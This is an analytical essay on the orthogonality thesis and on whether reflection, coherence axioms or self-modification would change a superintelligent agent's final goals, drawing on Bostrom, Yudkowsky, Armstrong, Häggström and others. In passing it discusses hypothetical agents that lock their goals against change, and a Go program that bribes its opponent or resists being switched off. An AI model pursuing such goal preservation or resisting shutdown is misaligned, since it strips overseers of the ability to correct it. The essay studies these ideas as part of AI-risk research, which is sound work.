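# Do coherence, reflection and self-modification constrain an agent's final goals?

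## The question and the terms it needs

A paperclip maximiser is an imaginary artificial agent that wants as many paperclips as possible to exist and wants nothing else for its own sake. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Paperclip maximizer* gives the usual description, in which the agent prefers whichever of any two actions it expects to lead to more paperclips. If this agent kept getting more intelligent and could edit itself, including whatever part of it makes paperclips matter, would anything make it want something else for its own sake?

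Paperclips are a deliberately dull example. According to a related entry, also titled *paperclip maximizer*, they carry little emotional weight, unlike curing cancer or winning wars. The question is equally open for an agent that wants to cure cancer.

The answer determines whether a badly chosen goal would correct itself. If agents acquire better goals as they become more intelligent, a builder who chooses the wrong goal has made a temporary mistake. Otherwise, the agent keeps the bad goal and becomes better at pursuing it. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, expect that good goals won't emerge as a system gets smarter, so somebody has to design them in. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic, arguing that intelligence evolved to serve an organism's needs and so comes with values built in. But a force strong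 enough to reform a paperclip maximiser might also be strong enough to corrupt an agent that started with a good goal.

### Goals, and what counts as changing one

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake; many writers call it a terminal goal or terminal value. An instrumental goal is something the agent wants because it helps to achieve something else it wants. The paperclip maximiser wants steel wire instrumentally, and it will drop steel as soon as another material yields more paperclips. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* gives a starker example, in which a person has a gun to their head. The person's final goal is now not to get shot, and their instrumental goals become whatever the gunman demands, down to the minute details, though they are exactly as intelligent as before. Agents change their instrumental goals all the time as they learn, so such a change is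 no evidence that their final goals have changed.

Armstrong informally tests whether a system has a goal by asking if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. If it ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances, making ice cream is probably one of its goals.

The most exact way to write a goal down is a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Yudkowsky's maximiser counts paperclips multiplied by the seconds each one lasts. If a history of the universe contains n paperclips and they last t₁, t₂, … tₙ seconds, its utility is

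U = t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ

so ten paperclips that last a hundred seconds each are worth the same as one that lasts a thousand. Outcomes are usually uncertain, so the agent weights each number by its probability and picks the action with the highest total. Offered a certain 1,000 paperclips or an even chance of 3,000 and none (all equally durable), it gambles, because the gamble is worth 1,500 on average.

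Armstrong distinguishes two meanings of "utility function". It can be a component of the program that the agent consults and a programmer could replace, or only an observer's summary of what the agent tends to choose. Neural networks and humans have no clearly separate component of this kind, so for them "its final goal" is a description that may be more or less accurate.

That makes it harder to say when a final goal has changed. The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked the mathematician Olle Häggström why a paperclip maximiser couldn't work out that preserving ecosystems is the worthier goal, and switch. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) recounts replying that an agent that did this never had paperclips as its final goal. Its real goal was something like "make paperclips until something worthier turns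 up". This reply is a bit too neat, in that it rules out by definition an agent changing its final goal through insight. Häggström concedes later in the paper that the reply is somewhat circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible.

A more useful standard is how the agent behaves. Its final goal has changed if it used to give up other things for paperclips and no longer does, even when nobody is watching and holding back wouldn't get it more paperclips later. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which set out much of this vocabulary, the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out that humans often don't know precisely what their final goals are, so what looks like a new goal may be a discovery about an old one. But he also describes a real change, in which someone who doesn't much like children decides to have one and correctly predicts that they will come to value the child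 for its own sake.

### Intelligence, reflection and self-modification

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning in general, whether or not the ends are sensible. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, but is indifferent to any that fall on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest ache on a Wednesday. Parfit thinks this man is irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that and says only that the man could still plan superbly.

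Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, whom Häggström answers, do not accept so narrow a notion of intelligence. They hold that a superintelligence would exceed humans in every domain, including ethical reasoning, and so would see what is wrong with turning people into paperclips. They may be right, but a definition can't establish it. If "intelligent" already means "has reasonable goals", a paperclip maximiser doesn't count as intelligent, but the definition doesn't change what the machine can do. Yudkowsky argues in *Orthogonality Thesis* that if an agent can build Dyson spheres, vast structures that would capture the energy of a whole star, it hardly matters for practical purposes whether anyone calls it intelligent. Bostrom's narrow sense leaves open whether skill in choosing means brings anything else with it, such as better ethical reasoning.

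Reflection is an agent's examination of its own goals and reasoning, which may lead it to revise them. Müller and Cannon, in a passage that Häggström quotes, list four ways in which reflection could fail to reform an agent: the agent could be unable to reflect on its goals, be able to but not do it, reflect but never revise them, or revise them but fail to act on the revision. The claim that a smart enough agent would think about its goals would, if true, rule out only the first two.

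An agent self-modifies when it changes its own code, training or successors, which may include changing its goals. A human who concludes on reflection that he ought to care less about money may go on caring about it for years, whereas an agent with access to its own code could in principle make that change the same day. It could also use that access to lock its goals in place. Goal preservation, which Bostrom calls goal-content integrity, is an agent's tendency to keep its present final goals.

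### Where a pressure might come from

Several other things might act on the maximiser's goal as it grows, and each needs a term or two.

Coherence is freedom from conflicts among preferences. Writers usually define it by the axioms of expected utility theory, the formal rules behind the weighted totals above. An agent that removes conflicts among its preferences may end up with different ones. Goals may also drift toward simplicity, measured here by description length, the number of bits needed to state something in a given language or ontology. An ontology is the set of basic categories in an agent's world-model, which is its picture of what exists and how those things behave. Changes to the world-model can cause a separate problem. A goal about paperclips needs paperclips to be a category, but an agent that learns better physics may find only particles and fields.

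Morality is another possible constraint. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone wants or believes. It doesn't imply that anyone will be motivated by those truths unless it is combined with another view, such as universalist moral internalism, Yudkowsky's label for the view that any mind that understands what is right is thereby moved to do it. Finally, competition may eliminate agents with some goals and multiply agents with others, without any single agent changing its goals.

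The list could be extended. Häggström's *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019) examines four challenges to the idea of stable final goals: moral realism, self-referential contradictions, the cosmologist Max Tegmark's argument from physics, and the messiness of human motivation.

### Content and structure

The content of an agent's goals is what they are about, such as a preference for paperclips over staples. Their structure is how they are organised, whatever they are about. Structure includes whether the goals are consistent (for example, free of circular preferences), how they are ranked, and whether they stay the same over time.

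A constraint on preferences can rule out some patterns without favoring any particular goal. Suppose an agent compares paperclips, staples and thumbtacks two at a time, with no ties. There are three pairs and two ways to settle each, so there are eight possible patterns of preference. Two of them are circular, for instance preferring paperclips to staples, staples to thumbtacks and thumbtacks to paperclips. The other six are ordinary rankings, and each item comes top in exactly two of them. Banning circular preferences therefore rules out a quarter of the patterns but gives no item an advantage. An agent with circular preferences must reverse at least one of them to comply, but the ban doesn't determine which.

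The distinction between the structure and the content of goals isn't perfectly clean. Bostrom allows for agents with final goals about their own goals, such as becoming an agent motivated by compassion. An agent could also want consistency for its own sake, which would make a structural property part of the content of its goals. These examples are special, though, and the distinction works well enough in other cases.

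### What a pressure can do to a goal

A pressure can have one of three effects on final goals:

- It leaves every goal's content as it was, and at most reorganises or fortifies it.
- It changes or excludes some goals without favouring a destination.
- It pushes toward particular content, so that agents with different starting points come to want the same thing, or one of a few things.

Armstrong makes a closely related distinction between two ways goals might fail to vary freely. He uses "incompleteness" for the claim that no human-designed superintelligence could have goals from certain large categories. "Convergence" is the much stronger claim that all such superintelligences would have one of a small set of goals, where "small" means smaller than the range of motives among humans today. He notes that people often argue about convergence when incompleteness would be enough to make their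 point.

Häggström, building on comments from Armstrong, offers a picture that covers the whole range of possibilities. An agent's final goal is a point in a space of possible goals, and the history of that goal is a path through the space. If the path can come to rest almost anywhere, intelligence does not constrain goals. If there is only one resting place, every agent ends up there. There may instead be a limited number of resting places, each with its own basin of attraction, the region from which paths lead to it. In that case the starting point still matters a lot. A path might also never settle, so that the agent's goals keep changing indefinitely.

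A quick way to check which effect an argument supports is to replace the agent's resulting final goal with a different one throughout the argument and see whether the argument still works. If it does, the pressure it describes does not select the goal's content. This check is original to this report, though it draws partly on Armstrong's remark about swapping one utility function for another.

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), imagine an agent whose final goal is to produce paperclips and who considers switching to thumbtacks. It would judge the switch by its effect on paperclip production, so it will normally keep its goal. An agent with thumbtack production as its final goal would normally refuse a switch to paperclips for the same reason. Since the argument works equally well for either goal, it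 can't explain, even if it is sound, why an agent would want one in particular. The claim by the computer scientist Omohundro (2008) that self-improving systems will be driven to represent their goals as utility functions also applies regardless of what those goals are.

The following argument fails this test. "Any sufficiently intelligent agent will understand that kindness is right; whoever understands what is right is moved to do it; so the agent will come to want kindness." If staples replace kindness, the first premise loses its support, because nobody has offered a reason to think that staples are right. So this argument, if it is sound, does select content. The goal to replace is the one the agent ends up with. Replacing the goal it started with would have missed the problem, since the argument is supposed to work on paperclip makers and staple makers alike. If an argument survives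 most replacements but fails for certain goals, the pressure it describes excludes those goals and does not favor any of the rest.

Instrumental goals can make the check look easier than it is. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of final goals, which seems a clear example of an argument that survives replacement. But he also finds that an agent's options can't always be ranked by how much power they give without knowing something substantive about its final goals. So a swap of goals may preserve the general conclusion but not the prediction of what the agent will do.

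### Impossible, unstable, unlikely

A claim that some goal doesn't go with high intelligence can mean that the combination is impossible, unstable or unlikely. Armstrong's list of awkward goals illustrates all three. The impossible case is an agent that wants to prove the Gödel statement (roughly, a true statement that a given reasoner cannot prove) for a more intelligent version of itself, a goal he regards as mathematically incompatible with changes in intelligence. An agent that wants to be much less efficient is possible but unstable. It could start at any level of intelligence, but "it won't stay there long". Such an agent is also unlikely, since it is hard to see how anything with that goal would have become intelligent.

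Claims of different strengths need different kinds of evidence. One coherent design for a highly intelligent paperclip maximiser refutes the claim that none can exist. Showing that the agent would remain a paperclip maximiser also requires an account of how it would change itself over time. Showing that such agents are at all likely requires facts about how agents come into being and which of them last. Much of the disagreement in this field comes from people defending a claim of one strength against critics of a claim of another. Weak orthogonality claims only that, for almost any goal, an arbitrarily intelligent agent with that goal could exist. Strong orthogonality adds that such an agent involves no difficulty beyond that of working out how to achieve the goal. Bostrom says in a footnote that his own thesis concerns logical possibility and doesn't imply that it would be easy in practice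 to give a superintelligence some chosen goal.

The essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts that a genius paperclip maximiser exists somewhere in the space of possible minds, but disputes that so thin a goal would last through reflection and competition. It argues that goals would instead move towards the pursuit of intelligence itself. Yudkowsky reports a different worry from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, with the caveat "if we're quoting him correctly". Christiano reportedly sees a significant chance, though it is not his leading hypothesis, that only some goals can be stable under reflection in powerful systems, and that human-friendly goals may not be among them. This is also a claim about instability, but it rules out some goals without predicting which of the others an agent would end up with.

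## What the weak and strong orthogonality theses claim

Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis in 2012, comparing intelligence and final goals to the two axes of a graph. His thesis is that "more or less any level of intelligence" can in principle go with "more or less any final goal". For example, a superintelligence could want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate digits of pi forever.

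The hedge "more or less" covers a few exceptions. A very unintelligent system might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal. A goal also has to be connected to how an agent makes decisions before it counts as the agent's goal, and that takes processing power and perhaps some intelligence. Finally, an agent that wants to be less capable is unstable. None of these exceptions rules out a highly intelligent agent whose final goal is to count grains of sand.

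The thesis resembles David Hume's view that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act, because action also needs a desire. If Hume was right, an agent couldn't acquire a new motive just by learning facts. But Bostrom doesn't want his thesis to depend on Hume, so he describes three possibilities, any of which would be enough for the thesis to hold even if some beliefs do motivate on their own. An agent might have another desire strong enough to override those beliefs, it might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring them, or its mind might be so alien that it contains nothing like beliefs and desires.

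### Yudkowsky's two forms

Yudkowsky split the orthogonality thesis into a weak and a strong form. The weak form is only that, for any goal that is feasible to work towards, an agent with that goal could exist. One possible design is enough, even if other designs can't have the goal. For example, AIXI is a theoretical agent that maximises a reward signal using unlimited computing power. A cut-down version, AIXI-tl, can care only about its own sensory data, so it would be hard to make it care about creating huge diamonds in the world. This makes AIXI-tl a poor design for a diamond maximiser, but another design might work.

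Yudkowsky also gives a general argument for the weak form. If it takes a million bits to describe a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possible minds, and anyone who claims that none of them has a certain property has that many chances to be wrong. He admits that this argument would work equally well for any property, so we learn little from it about goals in particular.

The strong form adds that the agent needn't be "twisted or complicated or inefficient". The goal can still be extremely hard or impossible to achieve. Nobody can make the number of apples on a table both even and odd, however clever they are. Armstrong points out that an agent can still have an impossible goal, and that mathematicians have occasionally tried to prove classical logic inconsistent.

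### The argument from payment

Yudkowsky argues that if aliens credibly offered us a million dollars for every paperclip we made, we would have no special trouble working out what to do. Suppose one plan is to run a small factory that makes 1,000 paperclips a day, and another is to spend a year building a steelworks and then make 10,000 a day. Over three years the first yields about 1.1 million paperclips and the second 7.3 million, so we would build the steelworks. We would also keep eating and do some metallurgy, because both lead to more paperclips.

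Now imagine an unpaid agent that simply wants paperclips. It has the same plans to choose from and the same arithmetic to do. If plan π would produce N(π) paperclips, the paid planner looks for the plan with the highest expected value of 1,000,000 × N(π), and the unpaid agent looks for the one with the highest expected value of N(π). Multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change which is highest, so they choose the same plan. A real person would eventually have enough money and lose interest, but the aliens can raise their offer, and Yudkowsky suggests a galaxy's worth of resources per paperclip.

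This is good evidence for the weak form. If people can plan for paperclips when somebody pays them, it is hard to see why an agent couldn't do the same planning unpaid. The argument also partly supports the strong form, since it suggests that planning for paperclips is no harder for an agent that wants them for their own sake. A paperclip maximiser will study electromagnetism if that leads to more paperclips, so it need not fall behind more curious agents just because it has no interest in the subject itself.

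The argument doesn't show that the unpaid agent would go on wanting paperclips. The paid planner can think hard about how silly paperclips are and still have a good reason to make them, because she wants the money. The unpaid agent has no reason beyond wanting paperclips. If thinking hard about a goal tends to weaken it when nothing else supports it, the unpaid agent would probably lose interest in paperclips while the paid planner kept making them, even if the two started out equally capable.

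Yudkowsky recognises this possibility and says the strong form would be false in either of two cases. In the first, an agent can keep wanting paperclips only by having a blind spot about how pointless they are, and the blind spot makes it less capable than a superintelligence that somebody pays to make them. In the second, questions like "How can I make sure that I go on pursuing paperclips?" or "What kind of successor would want them?" pose a special difficulty that doesn't arise for a goal like being nice to all sapient life. He doesn't count such problems as part of the ordinary difficulty of making paperclips, because that would make the strong form true by definition. Facts about self-modification could therefore refute the strong form. They threaten the weak form much less, because a paperclip maximiser with a blind spot is still a possible agent.

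### Armstrong's narrower thesis

Armstrong begins his long 2013 defence of the thesis by conceding that it is false if taken literally. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals so complicated that they would cripple the agent, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to describe or one that the agent needs twenty years to check. His thesis is only about which agents can exist, not about whether intelligence and goals "freely vary" in any dynamical sense, which he thinks could be hard to define. Since it's always possible to make an agent stupider, he only needs to defend the claim that highly intelligent agents can have more or less any of the remaining goals.

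Armstrong argues for this in three steps, starting with agents that could exist in theory. AIXI will maximise whatever reward signal it gets, and we can attach a reward to any goal whose achievement we can measure. AIXI itself can't run on any computer, so he imagines using something like it to design a more limited agent that would achieve a goal G in our world. If the design works, a real agent with goal G is possible. Anyone who denies this has to say that a human society with a million years and huge resources could never find an efficient algorithm with goal G. They also have to say that a human society strongly motivated to achieve G couldn't do it, because such a society would itself be an intelligent system pursuing G. This is much like the payment argument, with a society in place of one planner.

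The second step concerns human-level AI and draws much of its evidence from people. Humans have been religious saints, serial killers, foot fetishists and firefighters, and Armstrong thinks that if we can build human-level AI at all, we can probably build one with the goals of any human who ever lived. Among other ways to go further, he suggests building an AI from two parts, where the first punishes the second whenever it fails to serve G. The second part might serve G only to avoid punishment, and not as a final goal. Armstrong replies that a humanlike mind would soon adopt G as its own, much as some hostages come to side with their captors. This is a guess about psychology, and it might not hold for minds unlike ours.

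Armstrong thinks the thesis looks most vulnerable at the third step, which concerns superhuman AI. Superintelligence would have to come from some process, such as repeated self-improvement, and that process might not be able to produce every goal. His most interesting reply uses an Oracle, a superintelligence that accurately answers questions about the world. A human-level AI with goal G could ask the Oracle what would happen if it took each available action, then pick the action that best serves G. Together they would make a superintelligent agent with goal G. Denying this would mean claiming that nobody can build an Oracle, or that its predictions would stop working when an agent with the wrong goal used them. Either would be surprising. But the argument assumes that the human-level AI keeps goal G while taking advice from something far more intelligent than itself.

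Armstrong also asks why all superintelligences would end up with the same few goals. An agent that builds a more intelligent successor would usually want the successor to share its goal, and would take precautions if it suspected the goal was likely to drift. If the precautions failed, the errors might widen the range of goals instead of narrowing it.

### The strong form as a sum of code lengths

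"No extra difficulty" is vague about what kind of difficulty matters. One way to make it more precise is to look at the length of the agent's code. On this reading, the strong form claims that the code for an agent is about as long as the code for its intelligence plus the code that specifies its goal, plus a constant:

L(agent) ≈ L(intelligence) + L(goal) + c

The constant c is the same for every goal and can cover whatever joins the intelligence to the goal. Suppose, for illustration, that the intelligence takes a million bits and the constant is 1,000. If "make paperclips" takes 500 bits and "protect all sapient life" takes 5,000, the paperclip maximiser takes 1,001,500 bits in total and the protector 1,006,000. This difference is compatible with the strong form because it comes entirely from the goals. But if the paperclip maximiser needed another 50,000 bits of patches to stop it revising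 its goal, the strong form would be false. It might also be false if some goals added unusually few bits because the intelligence already contained most of the concepts needed to state them.

If a planner reads its goal from a separate file, the equation is true almost by construction. A mind produced by evolution or training may not separate so neatly into a planner and a goal. Code length also doesn't measure running time. AIXI has a short definition but can't be run. A short patch might also make an agent very slow, which would count as inefficiency in Yudkowsky's sense.

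Connecting code length to probability requires a further assumption. A standard one favours simple programs by halving a program's probability for each extra bit, so twenty extra bits make an agent about a million times less likely. Under that assumption, we could infer a lot from the strong form about which agents to expect, but developers don't pick programs at random with those weights.

### Possible goals and likely goals

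Neither form of the thesis implies which goals are likely in the agents that people actually build. Even if an agent could be built to pursue any goal, some goals may be much more common than others.

A common complaint is that writers on AI risk conflate the two, defending the modest claim that a superintelligence could have almost any goal and then writing as if they had shown that intelligence and goals are unrelated in practice, or that a superintelligence will almost certainly have terrible goals. The name adds to the confusion, since many people use "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". These writers often reason that goals compatible with human survival are a tiny fraction of all possible goals, so a superintelligence is very unlikely to have one. This would follow if agents' goals were drawn more or less at random from all possible goals, but the thesis gives no reason to think they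 are.

I'd call this complaint fair even of the original papers.

Bostrom's footnote is about logical possibility, but his main text also claims that it would be easier to build an AI with a goal like counting sand than one with humanlike values. That may well be true, but it needs a separate argument. Armstrong claims that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on goals. His arguments support this claim if it means that few combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible, but not if it means that high intelligence makes no goal much more likely than any other.

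Bostrom and Armstrong are both more careful elsewhere. Bostrom suggests predicting a superintelligence's goals from what its designers wanted or, if it began as a digital copy of a human brain, from what that human wanted. Armstrong expects a specific team, probably aiming at a narrow range of goals, to build the first AIs. He therefore thinks that for designers the thesis is mainly a warning that intelligence alone won't guarantee good goals. Tarsney likewise claims only that training a very capable system "doesn't guarantee" any particular final goal.

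Critics of the thesis sometimes make the opposite mistake. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* rejects paperclip scenarios on the ground that they assume "an absolute separation" between intelligence and values. But the weak form doesn't require the two to be separate in every mind, so it can be true even if they are never separate in organisms. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quoted in *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, more aptly criticizes the "practical version" of the thesis. He says that anyone who accepts it can't regard education and knowledge as instruments of moral betterment. But education can improve how people act without changing what they ultimately want. For example, someone who cares about children will repaint the nursery after learning that lead paint is poisonous.

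The philosopher Peter Railton makes a more serious case for a link between intelligence and morality. According to Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Railton draws partly on evidence about psychopaths to suggest that learning to respond to facts and learning to respond to ethical considerations depend on each other. If so, highly intelligent systems might develop moral abilities by default. Dung notes that this is strictly compatible with orthogonality, because Railton doesn't claim that an amoral superintelligence is impossible. Dung also replies that having moral abilities is different from caring about morality.

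Dung thinks a real challenge to orthogonality would have to show that an agent can't have or learn certain problem-solving abilities without having certain final goals. Reinforcement learning provides some evidence that abilities don't depend on goals in this way. Developers choose a reward function, and training makes the system better at earning the reward. This works for a huge variety of reward functions, including badly chosen ones. Some game-playing systems, for example, have learned to move in circles indefinitely because it earned them points. But it remains open whether such a wide variety of rewards could also produce the broad abilities of a superintelligence. The argument also depends on the reward function determining the system's final goal, a claim Dung defends only for an undemanding notion of goals as patterns in behaviour.

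### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object to how the thesis is used in arguments that AI could cause human extinction. They take the standard argument to have two premises, that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They accept both, but only by reading "intelligence" differently in each, which makes the argument invalid if they are right. In the first premise they take it to mean general intelligence, the human kind but more of it, and in the second, instrumental intelligence, Bostrom's narrow sense.

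Müller and Cannon then try using the same sense of "intelligence" in both premises. If intelligence is general, they doubt the orthogonality thesis, because humans can reflect on their goals and revise them, and a superintelligence should be able to do so too. If intelligence is merely instrumental, they doubt that a superintelligence would be dangerous. A Go program can beat every human with no information about the world beyond the board. To threaten anyone, it would have to take a wider view and realise, for example, that it could bribe its opponent or that it can't win if somebody turns it off. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to follow orders, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. They ask why a machine that can take that wider view would never realise that some things are more important than winning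 at Go.

Häggström replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. The Go program considers bribery because bribery might help it win, so it can take a wider view without questioning its goal. Likewise, the general can give up the battle to win the war without asking whether the war is worth winning.

The program may also be able to think that some things matter more than Go. In *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, an online discussion of the paper, one participant replies that agents can consider any proposition without being moved by it. Another asks readers to imagine being in a simulation where all real humans will be tortured forever unless white wins a game of Go. Most people would then happily bribe a simulated opponent without caring whether the bribe was honourable. This resembles the payment argument and has the same limitation, since the reader, unlike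 the program, has a further reason to care about Go.

A third participant offers AIXI-tl as an example of a superintelligence with a stable goal. Another points out that AIXI can't reason about its goals, so it isn't evidence about what happens to agents that can.

A machine would act the same way even if Müller and Cannon insisted that it isn't generally intelligent unless reflection can change its goals, as with Yudkowsky's builder of Dyson spheres. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) uses "intelligence" for the pursuit of a goal and "wisdom" for asking whether the goal is worth pursuing. On that usage, a paperclip maximiser that never doubts its goal is unwise, however intelligent it is, but calling it unwise doesn't change its plans.

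Part of Müller and Cannon's objection doesn't depend on definitions. The ability to take a wider view may be a single skill, in which case any machine with enough of it to be dangerous could also examine its own final goal. Dung agrees that a superintelligence could probably do this, but argues that it would normally have no motive to change the goal, just as the paperclip maximiser had no reason to switch to thumbtacks. This answers the objection if agents change their final goals only when they have a motive to, but it doesn't rule out a mind whose goals shift as a side effect of thinking about them.

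## What coherence requirements fix and what they leave free

An agent may also have a reason to change its preferences when they conflict with one another. Suppose a machine prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay $1 to swap what it has for something it prefers. It starts with A and $10. A trader offers it C for A, then B for C, then A for B, and the machine pays $1 each time. It now has A again, but only $7. The trader can repeat the cycle until the machine runs out of money, which is why people call this a money pump.

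The machine can stop the losses by reversing any one of its three preferences. If it reverses its preference for C over A, it ranks A first, B second and C third. Reversing its preference for A over B puts B first, and reversing its preference for B over C puts C first. Each repair works equally well, and each leaves the machine with a different favourite.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, the theory is chiefly about how an agent's beliefs, desires and similar attitudes cohere. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the best-known account of what that coherence involves.

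### The expected utility theorem

Their theorem is about lotteries, which give each of several outcomes some probability. A certain outcome counts as a lottery with only one prize. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems*, lists the four axioms, which in plain words are:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers the first, prefers the second, or is indifferent.
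- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance of X to the same chance of Y, as long as it gets the same thing in both cases when that chance doesn't come off.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it will give up a certain Y for a gamble between X and Z when the chance of Z is small enough, and will keep Y when the chance of Z is large enough.

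An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function represents them, meaning that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

Independence is the axiom that people most famously break, as in the Allais paradox. Many people would take $1 million for certain over a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people would take a 10% chance of $5 million over an 11% chance of $1 million. But the second choice is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options, so Independence requires anyone who prefers the certain $1 million to prefer the 11% chance of $1 million too. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, notes that humans are stubbornly incoherent about this paradox.

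The theorem also provides a way to find an agent's utilities. Suppose an agent likes a box of paperclips best, a box of staples second and a box of thumbtacks least. We can give paperclips a utility of 1 and thumbtacks 0, then offer the agent a choice between a guaranteed box of staples and a gamble between paperclips and thumbtacks. We adjust the odds until the agent doesn't care which option it gets. If that happens when the chance of paperclips is 70%, staples have a utility of 0.7. The scale is arbitrary, as with temperature, so utilities of 10 for thumbtacks, 17 for staples and 20 for paperclips would represent the same preferences.

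None of the axioms implies that the answer should be 70%, or that paperclips should come first. The construction also works in reverse. If you assign any numbers to these three boxes and rank every lottery by its expected total, the resulting preferences will satisfy all four axioms. An agent that wants thumbtacks most is as coherent as one that wants paperclips most. The theorem therefore leaves the choice of utility function free, with two exceptions.

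### Absolute priorities and unlimited goals

Continuity excludes absolute priorities. Imagine an agent that cares above all that nobody dies, and cares about paperclips only when they don't affect anyone's survival. If nobody dies either way, it prefers a million extra paperclips to none, and it prefers either outcome to a death. Continuity then requires it to accept some tiny risk of a death for the paperclips. The agent won't accept any such risk, however small, so no utility function represents its preferences.

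A utility function can get very close, however. If the million paperclips are worth 1 and a death is worth minus a trillion, the agent refuses any risk of death above about one in a trillion. It's also unclear what would force an agent with absolute priorities to give them up. It can compare any two options by the risk of death and use paperclips only to break ties, much as a dictionary orders words. Its preferences never form a cycle, so the trader with A, B and C can't take its money. In practice, though, almost everything it does changes somebody's risk of death very slightly, which would make exact ties so rare that it would hardly ever act on its preference for paperclips.

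The second exception concerns goals with no upper limit. Yudkowsky's paperclip maximiser has one, since its utility can grow forever. Now offer it a version of the St Petersburg gamble. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The agent gets 2 equally durable paperclips if that happens on the first toss, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third, and so on. The expected number is

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

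which is infinite. The agent would therefore give up any number of paperclips, however large, to play once. But every play ends with a finite number. If it wins 1,024 paperclips, it will hand them all back for another play, and pay a fee as well, even though half of all plays yield only 2. It would do the same whatever it had won. It also breaks Continuity, since mixing even a minute chance of this gamble with a terrible outcome gives something with infinite expected utility, which beats any ordinary prize.

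*Rationality in Economics* credits Gabriel Cramer in 1728 and Daniel Bernoulli in 1738 with proposing expected utility as an answer to this puzzle, when most earlier writers had apparently considered only expected wealth. If every doubling of your money adds the same amount of utility, the gamble in dollars is worth as much as a guaranteed $4 (ignoring any other money you have). But if the prizes grow fast enough, the expected utility becomes infinite again, and only an upper limit on utility prevents this in every version of the gamble.

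These problems don't arise for lotteries with finitely many prizes, which are all that the basic theorem covers. For the axioms to hold for infinite gambles as well, the maximiser's utility must be bounded. A paperclip maximiser with bounded utility still wants only paperclips but is less keen on very long shots, and the same would be true of a staple maximiser. So both exceptions exclude certain goals because of their structure, and neither favours goals about one thing over goals about another.

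### Preferences over whole histories

The axioms may constrain behaviour even less than this suggests. The AI researcher Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, gives a simple recipe for turning any behaviour at all into utility maximisation. Take the agent's policy, which determines what it does after every possible history of the universe. Then define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

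The agent earns 1 at every step by doing what it was going to do anyway. Over 100 steps it scores 100, and any agent that acts differently scores less. A robot that twitches on the floor maximises a utility function of this kind. The machine that paid $3 to get A back does too, if its utility function rewards exactly that series of trades.

Wanting this can be sensible. Grace points out that someone who pays to fly to Paris and pays again to fly home ends up where she started, but the airline hasn't cheated her. Shah concludes that being an expected utility maximiser doesn't make an agent goal-directed in the ordinary sense that Armstrong's ice-cream maker is. He doesn't deny that people might build goal-directed agents for other reasons.

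The philosopher John Broome's essay *Can a Humean be moderate?* raises a related problem, about people, for the view that your preferences have to be consistent but that reason doesn't otherwise limit them. His example is Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him, and staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could be in the mountains.

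Maurice can answer the charge that his preferences are circular by saying that staying at home after turning down Rome is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down the mountains, and that only the second is cowardly. He is then ranking four outcomes instead of three, and the ranking has no circle. People who make the usual choices in the Allais paradox can defend them in the same way, by saying that winning nothing after passing up a certain million is worse than just winning nothing.

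If Maurice may always distinguish outcomes like this, Transitivity never rules out any of his preferences. It constrains preferences only if some differences between outcomes can't rationally justify preferring one to the other. But a rule about which differences may matter is a limit on what someone may want. So anyone who thinks coherence constrains preferences has to accept some limit on what people may want.

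I think this is right, but how many preferences it excludes depends on which differences we say can't matter. If we say only that it can't matter which of two identical dollar bills you receive, you can still prefer paperclips to staples or the reverse. Saying instead that it can't matter whether a pain falls on a Tuesday or a Wednesday rules out the preferences of Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. Coherence doesn't settle which of these rules is correct, so the more substantive limits need some other argument.

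Broome is also asking what it's rational to prefer, whereas to make predictions about an artificial agent we only need to know what it does prefer. The paperclip maximiser doesn't care how a universe came to contain its paperclips, so nothing about the trading itself can make up for a loop of trades that leaves it with 3 fewer. Coherence does constrain this agent, but only because it already cares about one feature of outcomes and nothing else.

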